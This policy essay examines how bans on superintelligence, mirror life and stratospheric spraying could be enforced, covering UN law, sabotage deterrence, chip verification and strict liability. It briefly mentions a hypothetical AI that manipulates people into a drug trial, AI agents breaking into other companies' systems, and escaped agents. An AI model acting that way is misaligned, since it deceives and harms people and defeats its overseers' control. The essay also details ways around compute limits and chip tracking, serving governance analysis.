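The United Nations Security Council can already order every country to outlaw an activity. It did so in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, less than three months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution requires every state to prohibit terrorists, companies and other non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure dangerous materials and control exports. The resolution bound all UN members, including those that had never signed the relevant treaties, and several governments complained that the Council's 15 members were making law for the rest.

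A resolution on superintelligence modeled on Resolution 1540 could take effect in weeks, while a treaty might take years. But it would not solve the harder problem, because Resolution 1540 is about people acting without a government's authority, and the most capable AI projects may well have their governments' support. A committee reviews what states have done, but the resolution sets no penalty for those that do too little. Resolution 1540 would already cover terrorists who built a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but not a company making one for medical use or anyone trying to cool the planet.

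Any of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a resolution. Under both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Environmental Modification Convention, states take their complaints to the council, so the veto protects those five countries and their allies. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine and asked the council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation. Most members probably thought the accusation was false, but the United States could also have vetoed an investigation into a true one.

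The veto can also end enforcement the council has already agreed to. North Korea has built dozens of warheads despite the sanctions the council has imposed since the country's first nuclear test in 2006. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

Without the council's approval, countries can rarely use force legally. The UN Charter forbids using or threatening force against another state, except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. A training run that may produce a dangerous system next year is neither an armed attack nor an imminent one. A treaty between two governments cannot authorise them to bomb a third, because the Charter overrides any other treaty.

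In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then began a larger and more secretive weapons programme. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack had made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb.

The legal rules are the same in all three fields, but an attack would have very different physical results in each. Destroying a data centre could delay an AI project by months or years, unless someone had moved the model's files elsewhere. Bombing a laboratory that held a living mirror bacterium might release it. Shooting down a fleet of aircraft that had been cooling the planet for decades could cause termination shock, so an attacker would need replacements ready.

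### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think countries could restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang described one such arrangement, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". The name refers to mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

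The AI version relies on fear of a rival's success. If one country seemed close to building superintelligence, others would expect it either to dominate them or to lose control of the system. They would therefore spy on the project and sabotage its training runs with covert cyberattacks. If that failed, they could attack power plants or bomb data centres. A country that expected this would not start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals can already do much of this, and they recommend making the threat more stable by explaining it clearly and building data centres away from cities.

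Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons works. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage would probably fail, because governments could not tell when a rival was close to superintelligence or be sure of stopping it. A project about to succeed may look much like one that needs another five years, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, similarly argued in the magazine *AI Frontiers* that a government with poor information might miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project.

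The threat has to be effective as well as believable. Suppose, hypothetically, that a government has a 60% chance of noticing a rival's project in time and a 70% chance of stopping it if it does. The project would then have a 58% chance of surviving, and a leader who wanted superintelligence badly enough might accept those odds. A cyberattack that interrupts training may destroy only the work since the last saved copy. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them.

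A threat to bomb a data centre would usually breach the UN Charter's ban on threatening force. It might also start the war it was meant to prevent, since each side would want to strike before the other's defences improved. Sabotage therefore looks better suited to gaining a few months for negotiations than to maintaining a ban for decades.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that a future superintelligence could itself be the enforcer. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an agreement on AI should lose more than they gain by it. A well-behaved superintelligence would learn of this and would refuse to reward creators who had cheated, or would even punish them, so they would have less reason to cheat. Manheim accepts that an AI might ignore the agreement, but argues that its creators would be foolish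 to trust such a system. The idea would take almost no resources, but it deters only people who worry that their AI will be fair-minded enough to turn against them, not those who expect it to obey them.

### Where governments stand

None of the international declarations on advanced AI from 2025 and 2026 forbids anything. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers suggested that governments endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February and define a fuller list at UN talks in Geneva in July. They proposed that by the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing countries would start talks on a binding treaty. With less than four weeks left, governments look unlikely to meet that deadline.

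The organisers have held six workshops in five countries and report that participants at every one raised the same six dangers, including loss of control and help with making weapons. But it is easier to agree on which dangers matter than on where to set a limit. The closest the major powers have come to an AI red line is a 2024 statement by the American and Chinese leaders that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's systems to check that it is complying.

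On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and other leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement asks companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they release models, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. The statement doesn't name any thresholds or require anyone to stop at one.

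Leaders from 21 countries, including Germany, Canada and South Africa, and from the European Commission backed the call. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. Nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promise common methods for evaluating models, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This is the closest the text comes to a red line, but it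 only requires companies to be able to shut a model down and does not specify when they must.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) said the declaration lacked teeth. CeSIA helps run the campaign for red lines, so it was unlikely to be satisfied with anything less, but its criticism is accurate because the declaration has no shared limits on risk and no penalties. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

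Britain plans to go further in 2027, when it will chair the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a speech his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. So far the compact is a plan for shared principles, not a red line such as a binding promise never to build AI that people cannot control. Burnham has indicated that the principles should come before a British law on AI.

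President Trump has rejected this approach. At the UN in September he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. By November he was saying he did not mind some guardrails, but he still told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The Sanders and Casar bill would reverse this policy by directing the new department to work with the State Department on a worldwide ban. Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate one with Xi Jinping.

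Without the United States, the MIRI draft would lose half of its council. The Netherlands and Japan could still slow the growth of computing worldwide by refusing export licences for new chipmaking machines. The Netherlands, home of the equipment maker ASML, signed both declarations, and Japan, which makes other essential machines, signed the Paris Call. But neither country could do anything about the chips already in American and Chinese data centres, and both rely on the United States for their defence.

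## How a breach would be detected

AGI, synthetic biology and geoengineering differ greatly in how much someone violating a ban would have to hide.

### How nuclear inspectors work

Nuclear inspection is the usual benchmark because it has a long record, including some well-known failures. A state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA. To check these declarations, inspectors measure samples, seal containers, install cameras and compare what went into a plant with what came out. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

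The IAEA bases its deadlines for detecting missing nuclear material on how fast a state could turn the material into a bomb. It aims to detect missing separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, plutonium still inside spent fuel within three months, and low-enriched uranium within a year.

Nuclear material accounts never balance exactly. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kg, ten times the quantity the IAEA considers significant, could be missing without anyone being sure. Cameras and seals make up for some of that uncertainty.

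Undeclared sites are a bigger problem. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq worked on a nuclear bomb while inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take dust samples from surfaces. In 2003, such samples revealed traces of enriched uranium in a Tehran workshop that Iran had renovated. But inspectors had known to look there only because an exiled opposition group had exposed secret Iranian sites.

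Inspections also depend on the host government's consent. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer confirm where about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% was.

### How many chips a training run needs

AI chips resemble plutonium in being scarce, expensive and necessary for the forbidden activity. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40% of that speed in practice. In a day, one chip therefore performs

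10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations.

A run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the MIRI draft agreement, takes about 29,000 chip-days at 3.5 × 10^19 operations per chip per day. The power figures below are scaled down from an estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
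|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 kW | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |

The MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 chips unmonitored. But a company with 10,000 chips could break the limit in a few days, so monthly inspections, like those at plutonium stores, would be far too slow.

A late discovery would also be hard to put right. Inspectors can take away stolen plutonium, but Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that nobody could prove to a rival government that every copy of a forbidden model was gone. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 chips to train. The MIRI draft therefore requires American and Chinese inspectors to be on site and to approve any medium-sized training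 run in writing before it starts.

### Finding the chips

A handful of factories make almost all advanced AI chips, so Barnett expects tracking new chips to be much easier than finding those already sold. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through packaging and assembly to a declared data centre. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the cap, with its location and serial numbers. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen its destruction, so nobody could explain missing chips by saying they had been scrapped.

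According to the draft's commentary, where chips are already in use, data centres with 100,000 of them are easy to find, those with 10,000 are probably easy, those with 1,000 are an uncertain case, and clusters of fewer than 100 are likely to be difficult. Electricity use explains much of the difference. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts at only about 500, few enough for intelligence agencies to examine one by one. Sixteen chips, by contrast, draw about as much power as three home car chargers.

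A determined government could hide a larger data center by building it underground and generating its own electricity. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity to run 100,000 H100 chips. Chips' energy efficiency also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so in five years a training run of the same size would need about a tenth of the electricity.

Power use also doesn't show what the chips are doing. A data centre secretly training a forbidden model might look from outside like one answering customers' questions.

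### Checking what the chips are doing

To tell the two apart, inspectors need access to the building or to the chips themselves. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical methods:

- **On-chip records.** Security features inside each chip would log traces of its work for inspectors to analyse confidentially.
- **Network taps.** Devices that both sides had vetted would copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
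- **Power sensors.** Inspectors would repeat part of the declared work on computers they trusted, then check whether the declared total matched the electricity used. If it accounted for only 60%, the owner would have to explain the rest.

Baker and colleagues also describe three methods that rely on people: whistleblowing, interviews and spying. They think any one of the six methods could verify compliance alone if fully developed, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses. But many of the technical tools either don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a serious attempt to cheat.

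The study also assumes large projects, with thousands of chips running for months. Five thousand H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in three months. The methods are therefore better suited to the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill than to the MIRI ceiling, which the same chips would pass in six days.

According to the MIRI draft's commentary, on-chip controls that could resist a competent government would take another two to five years to develop, although cruder ones might be ready in months. If rivals didn't trust the available tools, they could switch their chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Barnett treats this as a last resort because everyone would also lose the use of existing AI.

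Checking where a chip is located is easier than checking what it is computing. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the signal's round trip takes one millisecond or less, the chip must be within about 100 km of the server. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering as part of its annual defence bill in late 2026, would allow this method for exported chips.

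The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives were more optimistic in private, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor of the bill, recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He has nothing in writing from Nvidia, but the tracking relies on timing a signal, which is not an exotic technology.

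The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" audits instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows the date of an audit can move chips before the auditors arrive. The IAEA makes some visits without notice for the same reason.

### People who know

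Interviews and whistleblower schemes need no new technology, and they work better on large projects than on small ones. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 18% with 20 people and 87% with 200.

The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of staff and still stayed secret for more than fifteen years, which is a reason not to rely on that calculation. Where the state can punish an employee's whole family for a leak, the chance that any one employee will talk may be close to zero. Whistleblowing is therefore a much better safeguard against a breach by an American company than against one by a secret government laboratory.

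Rivals may also notice when experts disappear or stop publishing. Barnett thinks a government would have trouble recruiting top AI researchers to a secret programme unnoticed, because there are so few of them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be building a bomb. A lack of publications reveals less in AI, where leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, and will reveal even less if AI systems take over the research.

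### What weakens chip counting

The five-year estimate for 16 chips is already too long. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and developers can train good models at this lower precision. The MIRI draft's commentary estimates two years, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed.

Better algorithms would shorten training further. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then in three years 16 chips could match today's two-year run in about 27 days. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly gain ranging from 3 to 60 times. At 60 times, the same chips could do it in 12 days after one year.

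Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a well-funded developer could get around the cap on chips in one place, and exceed the compute ceiling, by spreading a training run over several small sites. Rahman recommends limiting the memory in an unregistered cluster as well as its speed, tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) found it unclear whether training over slow connections could keep up with the biggest data centres. Even if it can't, developers could still use it to exceed a low ceiling.

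*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's objection that AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. That exaggerates the present difficulty, since the largest training runs still use specialised chips in conspicuous buildings. The objection would hold if a few consumer chips were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

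Chip smuggling is already a serious problem. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) contrasts two statements by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In May 2025 he denied there was any evidence of chips being diverted to China, and remarked that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was taking place.

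Trade records also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 for an H100, the difference would buy roughly 100,000 chips, though the true number is probably smaller because servers contain other expensive parts. Even a tenth as many chips would be enough to break the MIRI ceiling in three days. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing.

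A location check cannot detect renting, because the chips stay where the exporter said they would be. The American export-control agency, BIS (2026), issued a rule in November to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" and that linked data centres count as one.

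An H100 has 15,824 of those units, so the threshold equals about 760 chips. A Chinese company could rent slightly fewer without triggering the rule and reach 10^24 operations in about 38 days. The rule is meant to slow a rival rather than to enforce a ban, but it shows how far current controls are from the MIRI draft's limit of 16. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, and chip sellers have had little reason to ask where their products end up.

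### Why nobody inspects biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors because its negotiators didn't think inspection was worth arguing over. The Soviet Union refused to let foreigners search its territory. The United States had already given up its own germ weapons, thought such weapons had little military value, and doubted that inspectors could reliably find them. Since 1987, members have promised to send each other yearly declarations about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks. Only about half submit one in a typical year, and nobody checks whether the declarations are accurate.

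Members tried to fix this in the 1990s, and by 2001 they had a draft protocol of more than 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and highest-security laboratories. A small inspectorate would have visited some of these at random and investigated suspected breaches.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed because they required consensus. American officials said the inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories without catching cheats. European allies thought weak inspections were better than none. The United States also had secret plans for anthrax work to protect, which journalists revealed that September.

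Iraq's history supports part of the American case. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors there had far greater powers than the protocol would have granted. They visited a factory called Al Hakam in 1991, but for several years could not disprove Iraq's claim that it made animal feed and pesticides. Foreign suppliers' records then showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted that it had made biological weapons agents. Inspection worked, but it took four years, and the evidence was a gap in the accounts, as in nuclear inspection.

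That method would not find a small laboratory, because a few litres would not raise suspicion the way seventeen tonnes does, and an organism that reproduces needs no stockpile. The same incubators and DNA sequencers serve legal and illegal work, often in the same room. A mirror-life project would have to buy or make unusual ingredients, such as mirror-image amino acids and DNA building blocks, but companies developing mirror drugs use them too. It would be similarly hard to tell legal from illegal work by checking DNA orders.

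An outbreak might not prove a breach either. After the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak in 1979, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1994, 15 years later, an American-led team published a map showing that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory. A mirror bacterium would have no natural explanation, but doctors might be slow to recognise it, because the enzymes in standard genetic tests cannot copy mirror DNA.

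A working group has spent four years discussing how to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Verification is one of its seven topics. After its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on creating a body to review new science, but still disagreed sharply over controls on transfers of materials and technology.

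During the final session, on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The group's recommendations go to a conference in 2027, where any member can block them. Inspectors are therefore unlikely before the end of the decade, and a ban on mirror life would have to rely mostly on scientists reporting one another.

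### Watching the stratosphere

A large spraying programme would be the easiest of these breaches to detect. Some satellites measure how much particles dim the Sun's light as it rises or sets behind the edge of the atmosphere. Others bounce laser pulses off the particles, or map sulphur dioxide before it turns into droplets. Instruments on balloons can count particles directly. *HAPS through the Lens of Satellites and UAVs* (2026) cites a 2020 announcement by NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, about flying a particle counter on a balloon that can hold its position.

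In years without big eruptions, the stratosphere contains roughly half a million tonnes of natural sulphuric droplets. A programme releasing 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, enough for about 1°C of cooling, would keep around 20 million tonnes of droplets there, about 40 times the natural amount. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 17 million tonnes, for a programme that reflected roughly 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

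Natural variation gives an estimate of how large a programme could be without being noticed. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026), a design study for engineered particles, puts the variation in the surface area of stratospheric sulphate at about 10%. If the mass varies by a similar share, an extra 50,000 tonnes of droplets might pass for a natural fluctuation in the global average. Keeping that much aloft would take about 25,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year and would cool the planet by less than 0.003°C, which is too little to matter to the climate.

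Instruments could detect a smaller release if they happened to pass through the fresh plume. But that would not be enough to enforce a limit as low as 100 tonnes a year, let alone the total ban on outdoor experiments that the non-use campaign wants. To enforce either, governments would need launch notices, airport inspections and whistleblowers. Mexico found out about the Make Sunsets balloons because the company publicised them.

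Tracing a release to a state gets harder with time. For the first few days, scientists can use wind records to work backwards from the plume, much as they used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace banned CFC emissions to eastern China. Within weeks the winds spread the particles around the world, and *From Particles to Policy* finds that their origin can then be traced only if they carry a label. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* proposes that manufacturers build in a code for the batch, place and date. A secret operator would leave the code out, so labels are more useful for dividing responsibility among several governments that spray openly.

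The aircraft would expose a violator sooner. At full size, the programme that Smith and Wagner described would need more than 160 flights a day from a limited number of airfields. A government could blame a volcano for the particles, but satellites and seismometers would show whether one had erupted. The main risk to detection is neglect. Some of the instruments that governments would need to spot a spraying programme belong to the network that tracks the ozone layer, and that network is shrinking.

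### The three fields compared with nuclear weapons

| Breach | Footprint that is hard to hide | Time from breach to harm | Chance of an innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting plutonium (benchmark) | Gaps in the accounts, radioactive traces, large plants | Weeks to months to make a bomb | Low, apart from measurement errors |
| AI training on 10,000 chips in one place | 13 MW of power, a large building, chip purchases | Three days to pass 10^24 operations; time to harm unknown | High from outside, low with inspectors on site |
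| AI training spread over small sites | Chip purchases, staff | Weeks or months to pass 10^24 operations; time to harm unknown | High |
| Making a pathogen or mirror bacterium in a small laboratory | Almost nothing beyond staff and a few unusual purchases | Possibly days after an escape | Very high before an escape; still high afterwards for a natural-looking pathogen |
| Spraying enough to cool the Earth by 1°C | A fleet of aircraft, about 20 million tonnes of droplets | Months for changes in temperature and rainfall; decades for a severe termination shock | Very low |

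## Strict liability as a support or substitute for a ban

Inspectors would probably miss a small laboratory making a mirror bacterium, but if the organism escaped, its victims could sue. The threat of a ruinous lawsuit might therefore discourage projects that governments cannot find or have not agreed to ban. Proposals to use lawsuits this way usually call for "strict liability", a term with two meanings.

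In civil law, strict liability is a duty to pay for harm even if the person who caused it took all reasonable care. In criminal law, a court can convict someone of a strict-liability offence without proof that they meant to break the law or were careless. Prosecutors can use such an offence to enforce a ban before anyone is hurt, whereas a civil claim for damages is possible only after someone has been harmed.

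### Breaking a limit without meaning to

In many countries, speeding is a strict-liability offence, so a driver above the limit is guilty even if the road was empty and the speedometer was wrong. A ban on training runs above 10^24 operations could work the same way. A prosecutor would have to prove that a run exceeded the limit, but not that the model was dangerous or that the developer knew the run was over the limit.

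In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernandez argues for banning measurable precursors to AGI, with limits specific enough for strict liability to apply before a catastrophe. She cites American export law as one model, saying that it makes supplying restricted software without a licence an offence regardless of intent. That is true of civil fines, but a court can imprison an exporter only for a wilful violation.

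American judges are wary of long prison sentences without proof of a guilty mind. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for owning an unregistered machine gun because the prosecution had not had to prove he knew his rifle could fire automatically. The Court based its decision partly on the ten-year maximum sentence. Congress can explicitly rule out this defence, but doing so in a law with a 20-year maximum, like the Sanders and Casar bill, would invite a constitutional challenge. Strict liability would be legally safer if the penalties were fines and closure orders.

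*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues for strict-liability offences for developers whose AI agents endanger society as a whole. It compares an escaped agent to a chemical leak into a river, for which British law can punish a manufacturer even if it was not negligent. Developers have spent years trying to stop users from getting around safeguards and still can't, so a harsher law may not make agents safer, but a company can still decide not to release an agent it cannot make safe.

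A strict liability offence works best when people can control in advance whether they commit it. A company training an AI model can count the computing operations it uses and stop before the limit, just as an aircraft operator can weigh the sulphur it carries. Researchers have much less control over the result of an experiment. Under a strict liability ban on making viruses deadlier, the Australian researchers who accidentally made a lethal mousepox virus would have committed a crime, and might have hidden the result.

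AI companies would similarly have a reason to test less if they faced prosecution whenever their own tests revealed a forbidden ability. When nobody can predict a result, it would be safer to punish a failure to stop and report it.

### Paying for harm without fault

Most accident victims have to prove negligence, which means that the defendant took less than reasonable care and so caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

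*B* < *p* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p* is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* is the loss. If a $10 million safety test would have removed a 1% chance of a $5 billion accident, it would have saved $50 million on average, so the company should have run it.

In practice courts ask narrower questions. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who hits someone. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. An AI company that ran all the standard tests would therefore probably escape liability if a criminal got around its safeguards, and the court would not ask whether the company should have built the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) points out that victims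 would also need evidence that only the developer has.

American law already imposes liability without proof of fault for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and put others at serious risk even when done carefully. Someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger has to pay for the resulting injuries. Weil thinks courts should treat frontier AI development the same way.

Courts may refuse to apply strict liability. In 1990 Judge Posner, who wrote the smallpox scenario, declined to apply it to a company whose toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. Strict liability suits a mirror bacterium better, since no known precaution would reliably contain one.

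Critics worry that strict liability would hold back useful technology. Weil replies that if the benefits of a new model exceed its risks, the developer and its customers will still find it worth paying for the harm. But a developer doesn't collect all the benefits. A company whose model helped cure a disease would earn only a fraction of what the cure was worth to patients, yet it would have to pay for all the damage the model did.

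### When the harm is larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it has. If a project has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, and the company has assets *A*, its expected cost is

*p* × (the smaller of *A* and *H*).

Suppose *p* is 0.1% and *A* is $500 billion. An accident that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion if courts awarded $10 million for each death. The expected harm is then $10 billion, but the company's expected cost is only $0.5 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on removing the risk, although doing so would prevent $10 billion in expected harm.

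| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm to society | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $500 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $200 trillion | $200 billion | $0.5 billion |

Lawyers call a company in the last two rows "judgment-proof". Assuming $500 billion in assets is also generous, because much of an AI company's value is in its share price, which would collapse after a disaster.

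Liability is weakest against the risks that lead people to propose red lines. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so a developer would expect to pay no damages for causing it, however likely it is.

### Making companies pay for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting some of the money earlier, by having courts award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could have caused a catastrophe. Weil's example is an AI that runs a drug trial, cannot find enough volunteers honestly, and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and also for the risk it took by deploying a system that deceives people.

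Suppose near misses are *N* times as common as catastrophes, and a catastrophe would cause harm *H*. To make the company face the full expected harm, each near miss has to cost it *H*/*N*. It can pay this only if *H*/*N* is no more than its assets, *A*. For a $10 trillion catastrophe and a company worth $500 billion, this requires at least 20 near misses for every catastrophe. If there were 1,000, an award of $10 billion each time would be enough. If there were only ten, each award would have to be $1 trillion, twice what the company has. Weil accepts that punitive damages would probably fail in that case.

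A mirror bacterium might cause a catastrophe without warning, so this remedy seems of little use in biology. It suits AI better, because AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems without causing a catastrophe. But a judge who thought a system had a 10% chance of causing a disaster would award 100 times as much as one who thought the chance was 0.1%, and experts' estimates differ by at least that much.

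The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's own loss would be constitutional. If a near miss did $50 million of damage, a $10 billion award would be 200 times the loss. A legislature might have more freedom to impose a civil penalty, payable to the government.

Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would set the highest damages for the kinds of small harm that companies can reduce only by reducing the larger risk too. This approach is sensible, but it would require courts to know a lot about how AI systems fail.

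### Compulsory insurance

An insurer can charge a risky company more before anything goes wrong. Weil's plan includes compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising as models gain dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026).

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers overcome this problem by auditing customers, setting safety standards and refusing the worst risks. Some insurers have funded safety research, while others have underpriced their policies to win business or encouraged customers to hide information.

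Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, wants an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks from a few large developers. Trout thinks the best insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers, because each developer would help pay for the others' disasters and so have a reason to check on them. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it owned alone, since that would add no independent check.

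*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favours a mutual and suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. But the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital between them, so they could not cover a $10 trillion loss. A mutual could also fail just when people needed it if its members' models shared a flaw.

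Compulsory insurance can become a ban. If no insurer will cover an attempt to make a mirror bacterium, nobody can legally go ahead, and the legislature doesn't have to define a red line. Insurers might also refuse to cover useful research because they have no past accidents to base a price on.

### Executives and the most dangerous systems

In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, published on 24 September, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, demanded liability for AI companies and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. Executives have far less money than their companies, so suing them would compensate few victims, but they cannot escape prison by declaring bankruptcy.

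Aguirre had earlier proposed a more detailed scheme, which reserves the heaviest liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and expert-level intelligence. Creating or running such a system would count as abnormally dangerous. Everyone responsible would be strictly liable, and a victim could collect full damages from any of them. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

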